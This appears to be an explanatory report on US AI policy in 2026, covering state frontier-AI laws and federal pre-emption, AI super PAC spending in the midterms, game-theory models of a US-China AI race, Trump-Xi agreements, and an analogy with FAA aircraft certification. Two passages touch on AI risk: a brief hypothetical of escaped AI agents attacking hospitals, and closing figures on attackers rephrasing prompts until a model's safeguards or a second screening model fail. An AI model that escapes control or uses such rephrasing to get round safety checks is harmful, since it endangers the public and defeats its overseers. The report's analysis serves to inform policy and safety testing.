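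A White House letter was enough to stop an AI bill in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, had proposed a law much like SB 53. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that the bill was "unfixable". It had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

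Congress has since considered pre-emption proposals that, unlike Cruz's moratorium, offer federal rules in exchange. In June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft that would impose a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI, while letting states regulate how people use it. In July they introduced its safety rules separately as the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that developers would have to publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. States could not add their own duties on those subjects.

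### Is there a patchwork?

Supporters of pre-emption argue that a company can't sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. The CCIA also estimates that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate therefore depends largely on the assumption that pre-emption would speed up adoption.

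Some state laws conflict. Matt Schruers, who runs the CCIA, told a panel on 1 December 2026 that some states require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data that would let them do it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports his warning that small businesses bear the heaviest costs and may withdraw from some states. Both points are reasonable, and a chatbot start-up could face rules on children, privacy and consumer protection in every state where it has customers.

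They have little to do with frontier safety, though. The laws in California, New York and Illinois share a threshold and most of their definitions, and their main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Where the laws differ, a company can usually follow the strictest one. For example, a developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. OpenAI said that the three states were starting to create a de facto national framework, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). California and New York also let the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule, if one is adopted.

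Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, told Roll Call that the leading objection to the moratorium was that "you can't preempt something with nothing" (*What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026)). As of early December 2026, Congress has still not passed a national standard for frontier models, so pre-empting the state laws now would leave the largest developers with no binding safety rules written for them.

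One argument for a national law, separate from compliance costs, is fairness. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20% of the country's people and 40% of its AI market. If those states set the rules for everyone, voters in the other 47 have no say. Even Fiefia, who opposes a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI", thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

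### The money

In August 2025 investors and technology executives set up Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It supports light national regulation in place of state laws. *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026) puts its funding at $125 million. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that this is the network's own total for 2025 and that the main committee's federal filing showed $50.3 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them.

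Public First, on the other side, wants stricter oversight. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead the group. Scripps News reports that Public First's main fund had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, started in June 2026 to oppose industry-backed candidates.

Both networks get most of their money from people with a stake in AI. Accelerationists see Anthropic's donations as an attempt at regulatory capture. The state laws are limited evidence for this charge, because they mainly burden Anthropic and its biggest competitors and largely spare small companies. Still, Anthropic would spend less to comply with rules that fit its existing practices than a rival of the same size would. Leading the Future's donors have a more obvious interest, because they invest in companies that the rules would cover.

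Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Musk spent far more on the election, over $445 million.

The most expensive fight between them was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator behind the RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost despite the higher spending on his side, which weakens the common claim that the race proves industry money can end a career. The result may have hurt Leading the Future more than it helped. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million, and the network's only named Democratic donor, the investor Ron Conway, said he would not give again.

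### The November midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. These are some of the races in which AI money was spent, with sums from NDTV Profit, from *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), and from TechCrunch's figures in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

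| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) from Leading the Future and a linked group | Lost to Annie Andrews |
| Montana, 1st House district | Over $500,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) from Leading the Future; Guardrails Alliance against | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st House district | Over $500,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) from Leading the Future | Lost |
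| Florida, 25th House district | Over $300,000 in the primaries for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) from Leading the Future | Won |
| California, House | $3 million from Public First to a committee backing Scott Wiener (Democrat) | Won |
| Colorado, 8th House district | Public First backed Manny Rutinel (Democrat), an architect of the state's 2024 AI law | Won |

Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, with two still undecided when NDTV Profit counted, and Public First's won 10 of 17. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because the network backed many candidates in safe seats. A donor who supports likely winners can expect access to them but can't claim to have elected them, and they may still disagree with the donor on policy. The network spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then supported state AI regulation.

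Data centres mattered more to the campaigns than model safety did. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, and Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, both made opposition to data centres a central theme. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which over half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote, and large majorities opposed having one in their community, as earlier polls had suggested. Voters in 43 cities chose to restrict data centres.

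The exit polls don't establish that AI cost the Republicans Congress. Voters could call several things a major factor, and data centres were not the top issue. Most people who opposed a local data centre voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted Republican. A separate analysis by CBS News (2026) described the election as a referendum on Trump, with the economy the largest complaint. Some of the people who voted against Republicans over prices would have done so even if no data centres had been built.

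To measure the effect of AI, researchers would have to compare voters who felt the same about Trump and the economy but differently about AI, or similar towns with and without a planned data centre. The 43 city votes are better evidence of motive, because those voters were deciding only about data centres. But a person who votes against a data centre because of electricity bills may have no opinion on whether Anthropic should hire an auditor. The results show that a candidate could campaign against the industry and win in Texas, and that a Republican senator could lose in a state Trump had carried by 18 points despite several million dollars spent in the senator's support.

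The election has already affected the debate over the federal bill. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act's pre-emption so that it would set a minimum standard and let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the change. A federal minimum would give every American some protection, but it wouldn't give companies the single rulebook they have asked for.

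Either version would need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats, and Trump could veto it. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, cited the 60-vote rule as a warning to people who want regulation. The rule is at least as much of a problem for his own side, because state laws stay in force while Congress is deadlocked. More state laws are likely, since Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November and Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in Utah.

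## The race with China

Opponents of AI regulation often point to China. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, David Sacks argued that the United States could not afford to slow AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The argument behind this has four premises:

- The first country to build AGI will gain a lasting advantage over the others.
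- China is racing to build it.
- If the United States holds back, China will not.
- A Chinese lead would be worse than the extra risk of catastrophe that comes from racing.

The argument depends on all four premises. If China were not racing, the United States would have nobody to lose to, and if China would match American restraint, the two governments could slow down together.

### How long does a lead last?

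The case for a lasting advantage depends mostly on recursive self-improvement, which could turn a small lead into a large one. But if rivals can copy each advance within months, the lead stays small.

Chinese companies have caught up quickly so far. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's open model, Ergo, was 177. In May, the research group Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware).

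The gap appears to be wider in hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them about as good as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The two groups used different tests, so Epoch AI's higher figure doesn't show that the gap has started to grow again.

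The measured gap depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz similarly thought that Moonshot's model did better on benchmarks than in practical use, and his best guess was that it was six months behind.

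These figures compare only released models. Anthropic held back a model called Mythos to keep hackers from exploiting it, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. American companies may therefore be further ahead than the public scores suggest.

A lead of three to nine months seems unlikely to give a lasting advantage unless AI progress speeds up. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, and the Soviet Union still got them. But if models improve twice as fast as they did last year, a three-month lead is as large in capability as a six-month lead was then. Once AI does most AI research, three months might be enough for the leader to pull away for good. Racing would also be most dangerous at that point, because the leader would be rushing the process that advocates of caution fear most.

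### What Chinese documents say about AGI

China's policy documents only partly support the claim that it is racing for AGI. The government's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but it covered AI of all kinds, from medical imaging to self-driving cars. In April 2023 the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's highest bodies, told officials to take the development of "general artificial intelligence" seriously and to guard against its risks. The Chinese phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI of the kind that runs a chatbot, so the translation affects whether the instruction reads as a call to race for AGI or as ordinary industrial policy.

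The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is more specific. Its main targets are for adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government could meet both targets with models some way behind the frontier.

Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. DeepSeek describes AGI as its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, used Wu's announcement to argue against a one-sided American moratorium.

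Published documents suggest that in 2025 China's leaders cared more about applying AI than about reaching AGI first, though the documents can't rule out a secret AGI programme. American policy is one thing that could change this priority, because a government that sees its main rival racing for AGI has a stronger reason to do the same.

### Would China hold back too?

Nobody knows whether China would match American restraint, because the United States has not tried it. There is some evidence each way. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public. American federal law has no such requirement, although the Chinese rules are largely about political content. But Chinese developers have not copied the safeguards of the leading American companies. When the nonprofit SaferAI gave the Chinese model GLM-5.2 hacking tasks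 and biology tasks that could help make weapons, it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Two governments could both want to slow down and still race, because each expects the other to race. To see when this happens, suppose that two countries each choose to race or to pause. Using illustrative numbers, winning is worth 100 to a country, losing 0, a shared pause 40 and a catastrophe −100. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The probability of catastrophe is p, whether one country races or both do.

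If both race, each can expect

50 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 50 − 150p

The other outcomes follow in the same way.

| What the country does | Expected value | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses, and so does its rival | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Races, and so does its rival | 50 − 150p | 42.5 | 20 | −10 |
| Races while its rival pauses | 100 − 200p | 90 | 60 | 20 |
| Pauses while its rival races | −100p | −5 | −20 | −40 |

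When p is below about 7%, both countries do better in a race than in a shared pause, so neither has a reason to negotiate one. Between 7% and 30%, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which both prefer a shared pause to a race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. At 20%, for example, a country that breaks the pause gets 60 instead of 40. An agreement to pause would therefore need penalties for breaking it.

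When the risk is above 30%, a shared pause is stable because a country that broke it would hurt itself. But if one country races, the other still does best by racing too, so each has to trust the other to pause. At a 40% risk, a country should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. At a 50% risk, that threshold falls to about 38%.

Many people's estimates of the danger, including Evan Hubinger's of above 10% within a decade, fall in the range where the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Someone can therefore, without contradiction, believe that AI might well kill everybody and advise their own government to race.

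The result depends heavily on how bad a catastrophe is assumed to be. In the example, a catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, which is far too mild if it means extinction. If a catastrophe counts as −1,000, the two thresholds fall from 7% and 30% to about 1% and 5.5%.

The example assumes that one racing country is as dangerous as two, but a country with nobody to beat has less reason to cut corners. If a single racer is only half as likely as two to cause a catastrophe, and a catastrophe still counts as −1,000, a country should pause whatever its rival does once the risk from a two-sided race passes about 11%. Supporters of the race usually assume that holding back alone achieves nothing, but this depends on the technology as much as on China.

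### Two formal models

In the best-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

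A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. Armstrong and his co-authors call e "enmity". At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. They then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. When no team knows how skilled anybody is, itself included, all n teams choose

safety = μ ÷ (e × n)

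or complete safety if that number is 1 or more. More teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous. It becomes safer as μ rises, because skill then matters more to the outcome and cutting corners matters less.

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous. These are the chances of disaster from their formulas when μ is 2, meaning the range of skill is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

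| Race | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning. When every team's skill is public, the leader sets its level of safety in proportion to its lead, so it takes few precautions if a rival is close behind. Companies and governments now track the gap between American and Chinese AI systems month by month, which the model suggests is dangerous when the gap is small. Keeping capabilities secret is not an easy remedy because, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

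They fix the value of a disaster at 0, so a team loses no more from extinction than the prize it hoped to win. Roussel and colleagues removed this limit in their model of May 2026, in which two countries choose between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence. They assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing country wins and no chance under a moratorium. The other inputs are the leader's head start, how much more the winner gets than the loser, how uncertain the race is, and the harm from a catastrophe, C, as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

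For two equally matched countries, their formulas give the following thresholds for C.

| Conditions | A shared moratorium is stable above | A country should hold back even if its rival races above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage for the winner, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, two countries race if they think a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they hold back only if they trust each other. Above 8.9, each should hold back even without an agreement. Anyone who thinks human extinction is ten times as bad as winning is good should therefore support a moratorium even if the other side keeps racing.

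Roussel and colleagues call another possible outcome of an uneven race "Subversion". The leader holds back because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. With winner-takes-all stakes, low uncertainty and a head start slightly larger than the gain from cutting corners, this happens when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. American opponents of a moratorium predict something similar, with China as the country behind.

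In this model, however, a country that adopts a "moratorium" can still build superintelligence first, with complete safety. In the uneven race just described, the leader still wins 62% of the time when it holds back and its rival races. Holding back would look much less attractive if it meant having no chance of winning. The results therefore support careful development more than the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute wants, although two of the paper's contributors, including Anthony Aguirre, work there.

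The paper also argues that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a moratorium more likely. Its evidence, mostly from 2023 and 2024, includes open letters, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, and the founding of national safety institutes. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so the trend was less steady than the paper suggests.

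### Is a Chinese lead worse than the added risk?

Some people who are not accelerationists also fear a Chinese lead. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that whoever leads in AI will shape the rules for it, and that the Chinese Communist Party is the regime most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarian rule. This danger is serious because a government with AI that could watch everybody and replace its police and soldiers might never lose power.

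Racing is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose it raises the chance of an American win by w percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by r points. Then racing pays if

w × (harm of a Chinese lead) > r × (harm of a catastrophe)

If a catastrophe is ten times as bad as a Chinese lead, and racing raises the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, then racing is justified only if it also raises the chance of an American win by more than 20 points. It could do so if the two countries are level, but not if the United States is already 85% likely to win, because only 15 points are left to gain. American officials who say their country is far ahead therefore weaken the case for hurrying.

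A lead can also give developers time to be cautious, which was the idea behind the surgical pause proposed in 2023. Dario Amodei's position depends on having that time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he wants to slow down at what he calls the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". Restrictions on China's access to chips are meant to preserve the lead long enough to allow this slowdown.

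Chinese officials have the same fear about the United States. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software weaknesses at scale, putting China's critical infrastructure at serious risk, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If each government considers the other's lead intolerable, which Armstrong and his co-authors call high enmity, both will accept more risk than either would alone.

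### From a "Manhattan Project" to threats of sabotage

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its report contained little evidence that China had such a programme.

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and warned other countries that partnerships with authoritarian regimes never pay off in the long term. China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed drawing lines by ideology, according to Trend's *Čína sa ohradila voči politizácii technológií a obchodu*. In a statement on the summit, Anthropic asked for more attention both to AI's risks and to keeping democracies in the lead.

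In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". It called for lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and more exports of American AI to allies. It also supported some safety work, including research into how models work and government tests of frontier models for national-security risks. Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. He warned that the technology could become the exclusive game of a few countries and companies, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Κίνα προτείνει νέο παγκόσμιο οργανισμό συνεργασίας για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

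#### Chip export controls

The most concrete American policy is to limit the chips that China can buy. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips, and few companies can make the chips or the machines that produce them. The Biden administration introduced broad controls on both in October 2022. When Xi met Biden in November 2024, he criticised the policy as "small yard, high fences", according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

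Trump partly relaxed the controls in December 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. A few days earlier, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic had told a Senate hearing that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it would benefit commercially from tighter controls, in addition to the benefits it cites.

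US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China has ordered few H200 chips and is trying to build its own supply. He thinks China's chip industry is probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, where they had been able to rent computing power without importing the chips.

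China's models are only months behind, which is surprising if its chips are years behind. One reason is that a company that is behind can train its model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said that many AI companies use the method. Mowshowitz thinks distillation explains part of Kimi K3's quality but nowhere near all of it.

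When DeepSeek's cheap and capable models appeared in early 2025, some investors took them as proof that export controls on chips had failed. Amodei, whom ChinaTalk interviewed at the time, thought the models made the controls more important, because China now had a company that could use the chips well. The controls may matter more in future, because chips also determine how many copies of a model a country can run, and a country whose AI does its research will want millions. But the controls strain relations with China, whose leaders see them as an attempt to hold their country back.

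#### Deterrence by sabotage

"Superintelligence Strategy", a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who is now Meta's chief AI officer, argued against an American Manhattan Project for AGI because China would notice it and respond. They expected rivals to sabotage any state that came close to dominating the others through AI, starting with spying and cyberattacks on its training runs and going as far as strikes on its data centres if necessary. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, because the threat of sabotage would deter every country from making a bid for superintelligence.

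In the example of the two countries, such a threat makes breaking a pause less rewarding. When the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a country that races alone has an expected value of 80, compared with 40 if both pause. If its rival could stop it half the time and leave it with nothing, its expected value would fall to 40, and it would no longer gain by racing.

But nuclear deterrence works because everybody can recognise a nuclear attack. A training run about to produce superintelligence may look like any other, so a government might notice too late or bomb a harmless data centre. If recursive self-improvement were fast, the government might have only weeks to decide. The proposal would also make the two countries' AI programmes a possible cause of war between nuclear powers. The proposal is most useful as a warning that a country cannot count on racing to superintelligence undisturbed.

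### Beijing's reply to the slowdown proposal

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for an AI slowdown in three steps, the last of which was to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

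Chinese officials and state media replied mainly to the demands about chips. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. In KPBS's report, neither response addressed whether AI progress should be slower. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

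In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting nuclear weapons while America and its allies were restricting exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. Those treaties helped both sides, and each could count the other's missiles. An AI slowdown might look similar, but one that kept the United States permanently ahead would offer China much less. A Chinese government could therefore reject it even if it took the danger of AI seriously.

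### What the two governments wrote down

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May they agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, and Bessent said they wanted to keep the most capable models away from "non-state actors". Before the September summit in Washington, Trump rejected any negotiation on limits and wrote that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Justice Department). Xi said in Washington that AI should always remain "under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).

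A White House fact sheet on the September summit, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (Trump's preferred name for AI) and a channel for the two countries to communicate about incidents. The announcement set no date for the channel to open. It also did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, officials had still not settled the details (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*).

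An incident channel would not make AI agents less likely to escape, but it could still be valuable. If a swarm of escaped agents attacked Chinese hospitals from American servers, for example, a quick call might persuade the Chinese government that the attack was an accident.

The agreement that drew most attention in November was only spoken. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In China's account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for human control of AI in general. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November too, according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi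 Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026), although he had just promised in Shenzhen to oppose any "globalist regulation" of AI.

| Meeting | In an official document | Only in remarks or social media posts |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Trump and Xi, Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI, with another exchange by November, and a channel for incidents | Trump's refusal to negotiate limits; Xi's call for human control |
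| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, November 2026 | In China's account, a call for coordination on AI safety and for human control of AI | Human involvement in military decisions; "joint guardrails" |

The 2024 commitment was narrower but firmer. The White House put it in a statement and China repeated it in an official summary, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Bessent's version is also ambiguous. He said people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A missile-defence system that fires by itself would break the first rule but might satisfy the second. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

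None of these commitments limits how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States must stay ahead. China was threatening countermeasures against the new chip rules in the week of the Shenzhen summit, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

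## Testing AI as aircraft are tested

Nothing Trump and Xi agreed on requires companies to test a model before releasing it. But in both countries, an airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator has approved its design. In June 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that the United States treat frontier models similarly. Outsiders would have to test the models, and the government could block a release. His example was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

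The comparison with aircraft appeals to advocates of caution because flying has become so safe. But testing accounts for less of that safety than most people suppose, and the other causes are harder to copy.

### How the FAA certifies an airliner

The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on the regulations that a new design has to meet, which cover everything from the strength of the wings to how quickly passengers can get out. Engineers then list the aircraft's functions, work out what would happen if each one failed, and grade the failures by severity. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be, and the FAA's guidance for large aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives the limits.

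| Grade of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A small number of passengers badly hurt or killed | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

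According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the last figure comes from the goal that all of an aircraft's systems together cause fewer than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed only a hundredth of that total, or one accident in a billion hours.

Designers reach this figure by planning for parts to fail. The FAA tells them to assume that any single part will fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and to make sure that the failure is not catastrophic. Airliners therefore have at least two engines and several separate hydraulic systems, and engineers keep these apart so that one failure doesn't cause another.

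Software needs a different method because it doesn't wear out. A programming error causes trouble every time the right conditions arise, so engineers can't give it a failure rate as they would a pump. Instead, the FAA looks at how the manufacturer wrote the software. When an error could bring down the aircraft, engineers have to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, test every condition in every decision the program makes, and have other people check the work.

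Engineers also test the aircraft physically. On the ground, they bend the wings to one and a half times the heaviest load they expect in service, fire dead birds into running engines, and evacuate a full cabin within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. Test pilots then fly prototypes for a few thousand hours, deliberately stalling them and shutting down engines. If the results satisfy the FAA, it issues a type certificate, which approves the design. Each aircraft built to that design also needs its own certificate of airworthiness.

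Supervision continues for as long as the aircraft fly. Manufacturers and airlines have to report serious faults to the FAA, which can order repairs or ground a whole fleet. When an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, investigates and publishes what it finds. It often criticises the FAA's rules.

### Why three billion hours of testing would not be practical

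Suppose an aircraft has a probability r of failing catastrophically in any one hour. The chance that it flies n hours without such a failure is (1 − r)^n. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, testers need enough failure-free hours to make that chance 5% or less:

(1 − r)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 ÷ r

To show that the rate of catastrophes is below one in a billion flight hours, testers would need three billion hours without one. A single aircraft flying nonstop would take about 342,000 years. The world's airlines together fly very roughly 100 million hours a year, so they would need about 30 years. A real test programme of 3,000 hours can show only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000 hours, a million times the target.

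Redundancy closes most of this gap. Suppose a flight-control computer fails less than once in 100,000 hours. Engineers can show this with 300,000 hours of testing, or 34 computers running on a bench for a year. If an aircraft has two of them and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour less than once in 10 billion hours. But a shared power supply or a shared bug would make the failures dependent and the calculation wrong, so engineers also have to search for common causes. The FAA does not accept such figures alone as proof. It also relies on engineering judgement, and manufacturers can cite the record of similar equipment on earlier aircraft.

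By the same formula, if testers try 3,000 prompts and an AI model never gives a dangerous answer, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If people then use the model a billion times a day, it could still give nearly a million dangerous answers a day. To be equally confident that it gives fewer than one a day, testers would need to try three billion prompts without a failure.

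A million dangerous answers a day is an upper limit, and the true number could be far lower. The limit also depends on what the testers asked. If all 3,000 prompts were attempts to get help with a weapon, and only one real prompt in a million is an attempt of that kind, the limit drops to one a day. But attackers, unlike most users, rephrase a request until something works. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a person who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding, and can then publish the successful wording for others to use.

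AI developers also use redundancy, for example when a second model screens the answers of the first. If each model fails once in 1,000 times, and they fail independently, both will fail only once in a million times. But two models trained on much the same text are likely to share blind spots, so a trick that works on one may work on both. No one can trace a safety requirement to particular weights in a model, the way engineers trace one to lines of code in a flight computer. AI developers therefore have to rely more on tests than aircraft makers do, even though tests prove less about AI models than about aircraft.

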